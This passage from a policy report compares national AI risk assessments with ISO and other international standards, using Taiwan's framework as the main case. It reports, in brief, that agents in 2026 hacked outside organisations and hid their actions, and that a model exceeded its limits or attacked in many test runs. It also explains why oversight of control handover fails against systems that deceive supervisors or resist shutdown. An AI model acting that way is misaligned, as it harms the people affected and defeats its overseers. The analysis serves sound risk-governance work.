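| Separate rankings | Matrix errors when frequent harms are mild and rare ones severe | Ministers must still divide the budget |

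Separate rankings are the best basis for a national assessment, with a range for each harm and a few scenarios that cut across both lists. Publishing a single combined ranking would be a mistake, but expected losses are still useful for checking particular spending decisions, provided officials show how the answer changes with the worst case.

### Checking whether the estimates are calibrated

Estimates are calibrated if events happen about as often as the experts predict. If they give each of 100 events a 10 per cent chance, about ten should occur. The experts are too pessimistic if only two occur and too optimistic if 30 do.

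Waiting to see whether catastrophes happen is a dangerous way to test the panel's estimates, and also a poor one. If each of the 18 risks in the Delphi study had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, there would be only a 15 per cent chance that none did, so a period without catastrophes would be fairly good evidence that the panel had been too pessimistic. If the risks were perfectly correlated, the chance of no catastrophe would be 90 per cent, and such a period would be almost no evidence of that.

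Experts should therefore also forecast smaller events whose outcomes will be known within a year or two, such as whether an AI agent will cause more than A$20 million of damage by the end of 2027. Some such forecasts already exist for cybercrime. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expects losses reported to the FBI in 2026 to reach $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. A total far outside that range, such as $15 billion or $50 billion, would count against the experts' judgement.

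Experts who judge fraud well may not be able to judge a disaster without precedent, but officials can also test whether their answers are consistent. They could ask half of a panel about disasters that kill 1,000 people and the other half about disasters that kill a million. If the average answer barely differs between the halves, the experts are probably reacting to the word "catastrophe" and not to the number. A reader of Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* suggests also asking how likely the same harms are from all causes, with or without AI. If the experts give much the same figure, they may be blaming AI for dangers that already existed.

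## What compatibility with international standards achieves

Nobody can merge the Australian and Delphi results, because the two panels used different thresholds and defined the same words differently. International standards are supposed to prevent such mismatches, and governments often say they follow them. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs describes its framework as "aligned with international standards". According to Jiang, Hong Yanqing says China's framework also moves closer to international norms. Yet China grades AI risks on five levels and Taiwan declines to grade them, so alignment evidently leaves governments free to decide whether and how to grade risks.

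Taiwan's law requires some kind of alignment. Chambers explains that the ministry must refer to international standards or norms and promote a classification that works internationally. That could mean very little or a great deal, depending on what two countries have in common:

| Level | What the countries share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | The meaning of words | "Severe harm" starts at the same number of deaths |
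| Process | The steps of an assessment | Both identify risks before rating them |
| Risk lists | The categories that officials check | Both look for deepfake fraud and unauthorised agents |
| Tests | The way they measure a risk | Both give a model the same hacking task under the same conditions |
| Acceptance of results | Trust in each other's findings | Taipei relies on a test done in Singapore |

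Countries can list the same AI risks but define terms differently. Taiwan and China both list deepfakes and loss of control, but Taiwan uses "inherent risk" to mean the risk before safeguards, while China uses it to mean a flaw in the technology.

### What four ISO standards require

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. Four of its standards matter most here, and it publishes three of them jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

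ISO 31000 covers every kind of risk and sets out the usual risk management cycle, from identification to review. ISO (2018) recommends that an organisation first define the scope of its assessment and its criteria for judging risks. It also recommends consulting the people affected and keeping records throughout. Each organisation chooses its own criteria, including how to measure likelihood and how to take account of several risks at once. These are guidelines, so nobody can be certified against them.

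ISO/IEC 23894 adapts this advice to AI. The European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), follows the clauses of ISO 31000 and adds guidance only where AI requires it. It adds nothing, for example, on customising risk management to the organisation. Its annexes are more specific. According to *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary by the American standards institute ANSI, the sources of risk to consider include a lack of transparency, the level of automation and problems specific to machine learning.

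ISO/IEC 42001 sets firm requirements, and a company can be certified as meeting them. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). For the brokerage with the trading agent to be certified, its directors must adopt an AI policy and set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. Staff must then assess the possible consequences for the firm, individuals and society, and their likelihood "where applicable". They must compare their safeguards with a reference list, justify omitting any listed safeguard, and ask management to approve the remaining risk. They must also assess how the agent's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people.

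The certificate would show that the brokerage has a working system for managing AI risk, but somebody would still have to test the agent to learn whether it can find a stored password and borrow against a customer's account.

ISO/IEC 42005 gives more detailed guidance on effects outside the company. It recommends assessing how a system and its foreseeable applications may affect individuals, groups and society, from design until after release (ISO, 2025). It also covers how to feed the results into a company's risk management (IEC, 2025). Following this guidance brings company practice closer to a national assessment, although each company still assesses only its own systems.

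Even the definition of "risk" varies. ISO's *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018) shares the Orange Book's definition, the effect of uncertainty on objectives. That effect can be good or bad, so a trading agent's unexpected profits would count as a risk. The EU's AI Act uses a narrower definition, the probability and severity of harm. CEN-CENELEC's edition of ISO/IEC 23894 acknowledges that international standards define risk in significantly different ways and that this often causes confusion.

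### Taiwan's four steps beside ISO 31000

A crosswalk is a table that matches the parts of one framework to those of another. Taiwan's procedure fits ISO 31000 fairly well:

| Taiwan's step | Matching part of ISO 31000 | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| List the uses of AI | Scope and context | Closely |
| Identify risks | Risk identification | Closely, though Taiwan supplies a list of 20 subtypes |
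| Assess severity | Risk analysis and evaluation | Partly: **Taiwan ignores existing safeguards here** and has no column for likelihood |
| Respond | Risk treatment | Closely, except that Taiwan first reviews existing safeguards at this step |
| Repeat at the next inventory, and consult throughout | Monitoring, review and consultation | Partly, because Taiwan sets few deadlines |

In the ISO process, an analyst considers how effective existing safeguards are before deciding how serious a risk is. Taiwan's regulators consider safeguards only after they have attached a legal label to the use of AI.

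In the voice-cloning example, the scam has 2,000 victims a year before safeguards and 400 after them. If Taiwan and another country both treat more than 1,000 victims as severe, Taiwan would call the scam severe, but the other country would not if it applied the threshold after accounting for payment delays. An outsider comparing the two registers might conclude that Taiwan had worse fraud or weaker banks. The easiest solution is to publish both figures.

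The treatment of likelihood is a more serious difference, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs has been inconsistent about it. In its March 2026 report on how AI affects people's rights, the ministry scored risks by multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a five-point scale, and cited international risk management practice as its model. Four months later it published a framework that leaves likelihood out. International practice can apparently support either method, so it is little help in choosing between them.

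The claim of alignment by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs is also broader than its use of particular standards. In the July framework, the ministry names ISO 23894 and 42001 as resources that companies might consult when they write their own rules, but regulators don't have to apply either standard when they fill in the form. The ministry also promises to review its list of risks regularly in light of new research and changes to international standards.

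### Twenty subtypes and 24 subdomains

Taiwan's list resembles foreign work more than its procedure does. The closest comparison is the MIT AI Risk Repository. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,612 risks from 65 existing classifications and sorts them into 24 subdomains.

Based on their descriptions, 18 of Taiwan's 20 subtypes have a clear counterpart among the repository's 24, and several names are almost identical in translation. "Overreliance and unsafe use" and "increased inequality and decline in employment quality" appear in both. But the Taiwanese framework doesn't cite the repository, and two groups drawing on the same literature could arrive at similar categories.

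The subtypes that cover deepfakes, influence operations and loss of control compare as follows:

| Taiwan's subtype | Closest MIT subdomain | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deepfake abuse | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | MIT also includes cheating, such as plagiarism |
| Cognitive warfare | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | MIT also includes surveillance and censorship |
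| Behaviour that departs from human intent | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | MIT includes systems that seek power or spread copies of themselves |
| Dangerous capabilities | AI possessing dangerous capabilities | MIT names more abilities, including awareness of its own situation |
| Loss of human autonomy | Loss of human agency and autonomy | Very little |
| Unauthorised behaviour by agents | Multi-agent risks (in part) | Taiwan also covers a single agent that exceeds its authority |

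Taiwan's description of behaviour that departs from human intent is much milder than MIT's. The ministry attributes the problem to badly set goals, so a regulator may never ask whether a system could seek power or copy itself. But Taiwan has a separate entry for intellectual property and a more detailed one for agents, which is useful now that agents have broken into outside systems.

Three MIT subdomains have no real equivalent in Taiwan. The welfare of AI systems is an understandable omission from a form for industry regulators. The omission of governance failure is more awkward, because the officials who fill in the form might be responsible for the failure. Lack of capability or robustness, which covers systems that work badly, is the missing category most likely to matter. It accounts for 9 per cent of the risks in the repository, more than any other subdomain. If a hospital's agent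 ordered the wrong drug because it couldn't handle an unusual prescription, a regulator could record the error under false output or over-reliance, but neither category describes it well.

Taiwan's list is still broad by international standards. The classifications that Slattery and colleagues reviewed cover eight of the 24 subdomains on average, and the broadest covers 19. But a country that copied all 24 would know only which risks to examine. The repository records what other people have written about, so a risk may appear often because it is fashionable, while multi-agent risks appear in only 5 per cent of the documents.

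### Agreements beyond ISO

NIST has published crosswalks that match parts of its AI Risk Management Framework to parts of ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC 42001, and guidance from Japan and Singapore. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company that has finished its "measure" work can look up which ISO clauses that work helps to satisfy. This saves paperwork, but two companies can complete matching clauses and still reach opposite conclusions about the same AI agent.

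The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, has done the most to establish shared terms. The EU based its legal definition of an AI system on the OECD's. In February 2025 the OECD published a common format for reporting AI incidents. If governments used it, officials could compare a report of an AI agent that hacked a hospital in Osaka with a report of one that hacked a hospital in Lyon.

The G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. The code covers both deepfakes and loss of control, because it calls for ways to authenticate content and lists models that copy themselves among the risks to examine. Since February 2025, companies have been able to answer a standard set of questions about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. Readers can compare what companies claim to do, but the companies write the answers themselves,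 so readers can't tell whether the safeguards work.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a risk assessment method called HUDERIA in November 2024. Assessors examine the context, consult the people affected, rate the effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and plan how to reduce any harm. They consider each effect's severity, reach, likelihood and reversibility. The method suits sexual deepfakes and election interference, where the harm to rights is direct. Considering reversibility would also help assessors with loss of control, though they would first need a believable scenario.

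European "harmonised standards" have more legal force. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the AI Act requirements it covers. The European standards bodies missed their original April 2025 deadline for the standards on high-risk AI, which was one of the main reasons the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses. These standards cover subjects such as human oversight and cybersecurity. For deepfake labels and the most capable models, the EU relies on its codes of practice.

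European adoption of an international standard does not by itself make it a harmonised standard. The European edition of ISO's *Information technology* (2023) records that European standards bodies approved ISO/IEC 42001 without changes on 13 March 2026, but that approval alone does not give a certified company a presumption of complying with the AI Act. The Act protects people's health, safety and rights, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company decide which risks are acceptable in light of its own objectives.

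The most promising arrangement for addressing loss of control is the international network of AI safety and security institutes. Government bodies from nine countries and the EU launched it in November 2024, and a year later gave it a name that emphasises measurement and evaluation. Its members have run joint tests, including one in 2025 that examined whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud and cyber attacks.

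Shared tests are necessary because small changes in a test can alter the result. For example, the rate at which Mythos 5 exceeded its limits or attacked ranged from about 20 to 83 per cent in three sets of runs. Each figure may be correct for its own setup, but if one government used the lowest and another the highest, they would disagree about the model.

### Why governments want compatibility

Compatibility with international standards makes a country's rules easier to defend under trade law. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. A regulation that follows such a standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. If Taiwan required every household robot to have an emergency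 stop that met an international standard, a foreign manufacturer would struggle to challenge the rule. It would have a better case if the rule required a design that only Taiwanese factories made.

The agreement covers goods, so it matters more for robots and medical devices than for online chatbots. It also leaves room for national security measures. Trade law therefore doesn't justify a government's failure to regulate dangerous models.

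Cost is a more practical reason. Suppose a company sells a medical AI system in five countries, and each country requires its own US$100,000 test. If all five accepted one test, the company would save US$400,000. Fewer duplicate tests would also free specialists to test for things that nobody has examined yet. Chambers reports that Taiwan's AI evaluation centre aims to help products that meet international standards reach foreign markets. In a separate document on testing AI, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs cites work by the OECD, ISO, the EU and NIST, which the centre can draw on.

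The best reason, at least for loss of control, is access to other countries' evidence. At the 3.2 per cent yearly chance derived from the Australian estimates, one country would wait decades for a harmful incident, but 20 similar countries would together have one about every 19 months:

12 ÷ (20 × 0.032) ≈ 19

The 20 countries could learn from one another's incidents only if they recorded the same kind of event, and they currently have no common definition of loss of control. Pooling incident records also works less well if all 20 use the same few models, because their incidents might then happen at about the same time, leaving little chance to learn from one before the next.

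Fraud investigators need foreign cooperation because a scammer may call Taipei from one country using software hosted in another. They have less need for foreign cases, since they have thousands of their own.

### Taiwan's place outside ISO

Taiwan isn't a member of ISO. Member bodies have the right to be represented on the committees that write standards, and they vote on drafts. China is a member, so it may help write rules that Taiwan ends up following without having had a say in them.

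The exclusion matters less in practice than it sounds, because anyone can buy an ISO standard and follow it. The International Trade Administration's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide* reports that Taiwan bases its national standards mainly on those of ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union. In November 2024, for example, the standards bureau, BSMI, issued a national standard on sending health data across borders that draws on a 2013 ISO standard. BSMI's newsletter *標準資料電子報 第 194 期* (2024) also introduced Taiwanese companies to the new AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, only three months after ISO published it.

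Taiwan also belongs to some of the networks that help countries accept one another's results. It takes part, under the name Chinese Taipei, in an international arrangement for recognising national measurement standards, according to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures' page *Associate*. The Taiwan Accreditation Foundation, which checks the competence of laboratories, is a member of the main international body for laboratory accreditation, according to APLMF's *Chinese Taipei*. A foreign buyer therefore has good reason to trust a Taiwanese laboratory's measurement of a robot's battery voltage.

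AI testing has fewer such arrangements. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* announced a scheme, effective 17 February 2025, to accredit the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Taiwan could recognise those certificates without joining ISO. But the certificates cover how a company manages AI, and there is no comparable scheme under which Taiwan could accept a Singaporean finding that a model doesn't deceive its testers.

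Exclusion from political forums may harm Taiwan more. Tseng points out in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework* that Taiwan published its framework on 7 July 2026, the second day of a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva. Taiwan has no seat at the UN, and it was not among the founders of the network of AI institutes. It can read the network's published results, but its regulators may most need the unpublished details of a test or an incident. Agreements with individual institutes would be a sensible substitute, and Taiwan could offer its long experience of influence operations in return.

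### Standards for deepfakes and for loss of control

Standards for synthetic media are further along, at least for tracing where a file came from. The best known is Content Credentials, a specification from an industry coalition called C2PA, which ISO has taken up as a draft international standard, ISO 22144. It works in three stages:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator records how it made or changed a file.
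2. It calculates a short digital fingerprint of the content and signs the record with a secret key.
3. A viewer's software checks the signature and recalculates the fingerprint. If somebody has altered the content since, the fingerprints won't match.

A common format is especially valuable for videos because they cross borders easily. A clip made with a Chinese generator may appear on an American platform and mislead a voter in India, and companies in all three countries would need software that can read the same record.

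Like labels, credentials wouldn't stop the forged video of Taiwan's finance minister. Even if the generator added a record, a criminal could remove it by filming the video off a screen. As long as most honest videos also lack credentials, a missing one doesn't prove that a video is forged. The finance ministry could benefit more from signing its genuine announcements, so that banks and broadcasters could check whether a sudden freeze on withdrawals was real. A valid signature would show who issued the video and that nobody had changed it, but not that the minister was telling the truth.

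Standards for influence operations are harder to set. Text is easy to copy without the record of its origin, and a network of fake accounts can spread genuine footage with a false caption. Assessors also lack a standard for measuring the effects of these operations.

The ISO document most relevant to loss of control is ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on keeping automated AI systems controllable. It covers whether people can observe a system's state, how they take over from it, and how long the handover takes. If a chemical plant's operators need two minutes to take control from an agent but the reactor can overheat in one, the design is unsafe even with an off switch and trained operators. A specification that makes engineers compare those two times could prevent a serious accident.

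It would help less with a system that resists supervision. An operator who checks a system's state has to trust what the system reports, and the agents that hacked outside organisations in 2026 sometimes hid what they were doing. ISO has no standard test for whether a model deceives its supervisors, copies itself or survives an attempt to shut it down. Governments have to rely on developers' own tests, the EU's code of practice and the work of the AI institutes.

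The main international instruments cover the two kinds of harm unevenly:

| Instrument | Deepfakes and influence operations | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Foreseeable misuse of a company's system | The company's own safeguards |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Fraud and disinformation | Conflicting goals, dangerous capabilities and multi-agent risks |
| G7 code and reporting framework | Ways to authenticate content | Models that copy themselves |
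| HUDERIA | Effects on rights and democracy | Mainly through its measure of reversibility |
| Content Credentials | A file's origin and changes | – |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | – | Handover of control to people |
| Network of AI institutes | Some tests related to fraud | Joint tests of agents |

Waiting for ISO to fill the gaps would be a mistake. ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, but Europe did not approve it until 27 months later, even though it made no changes. At the pace of early 2026, the length of cyber task that AI can complete alone would grow more than fortyfold in that time. A standard for agents should therefore cover things that change slowly, such as how to report an incident and what testers must disclose. The institutes could update the test tasks every few months.

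### Can a standard for companies settle what a country will tolerate?

Critics of alignment with international standards can argue that standards written for organisations don't cover what a national government has to assess. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a brokerage decides how much risk it will accept. A government has to consider customers who never agreed to that decision, and other firms that would suffer in a market panic.

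Small risks that look reasonable to each company can also add up to a national one. Suppose 500 companies use AI agents, and each accepts a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a serious incident. If the incidents are independent, the chance that the country has at least one in a year is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

or nearly two in five. All 500 companies could hold a valid certificate. If they all used the same model and it failed everywhere at once, the chance would be only one in 1,000, but the country would have 500 incidents on the same day. No single company's assessment would show which of the two situations the country was in.

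This objection is right about tolerance. Elected governments should decide whether to accept a two-in-five chance of a serious incident in exchange for cheaper services, because that is a political choice. ISO's guidelines leave the criteria to whoever uses them, so a ministry could follow ISO 31000 faithfully and tolerate far more risk than its neighbour.

ISO/IEC 42001 partly supports the argument that a common process makes results comparable. It requires a method that gives "consistent, valid and comparable results" when a company repeats its assessment, so the brokerage can compare this year with last year. But it doesn't let a government compare the brokerage with a hospital, because the two may define a serious incident differently. The Australian and Delphi studies showed that similar steps aren't enough to make results comparable between countries either.

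A shared process becomes much more useful when assessors also publish what they measured. For each risk, they would describe the event, give the period covered and the harm in deaths and money, state whether the estimate accounts for safeguards, and cite the tests or records behind it. Taiwan could then keep its rule on inherent risk, and Britain could keep its matrix. Officials in either country could convert the other's findings to their own system and see whether a disagreement came from different evidence or from a different tolerance for the risk.

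Governments would still find it hard to compare the risks of rare disasters exactly. ISO 31000 warns that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify and generally recommends combining several techniques when the consequences could be severe. For loss of control, governments could do this by exchanging scenarios and test results alongside their probability ranges. A government could still tolerate more risk than its neighbours, but it would have to justify that choice to its own citizens without appealing to international alignment.
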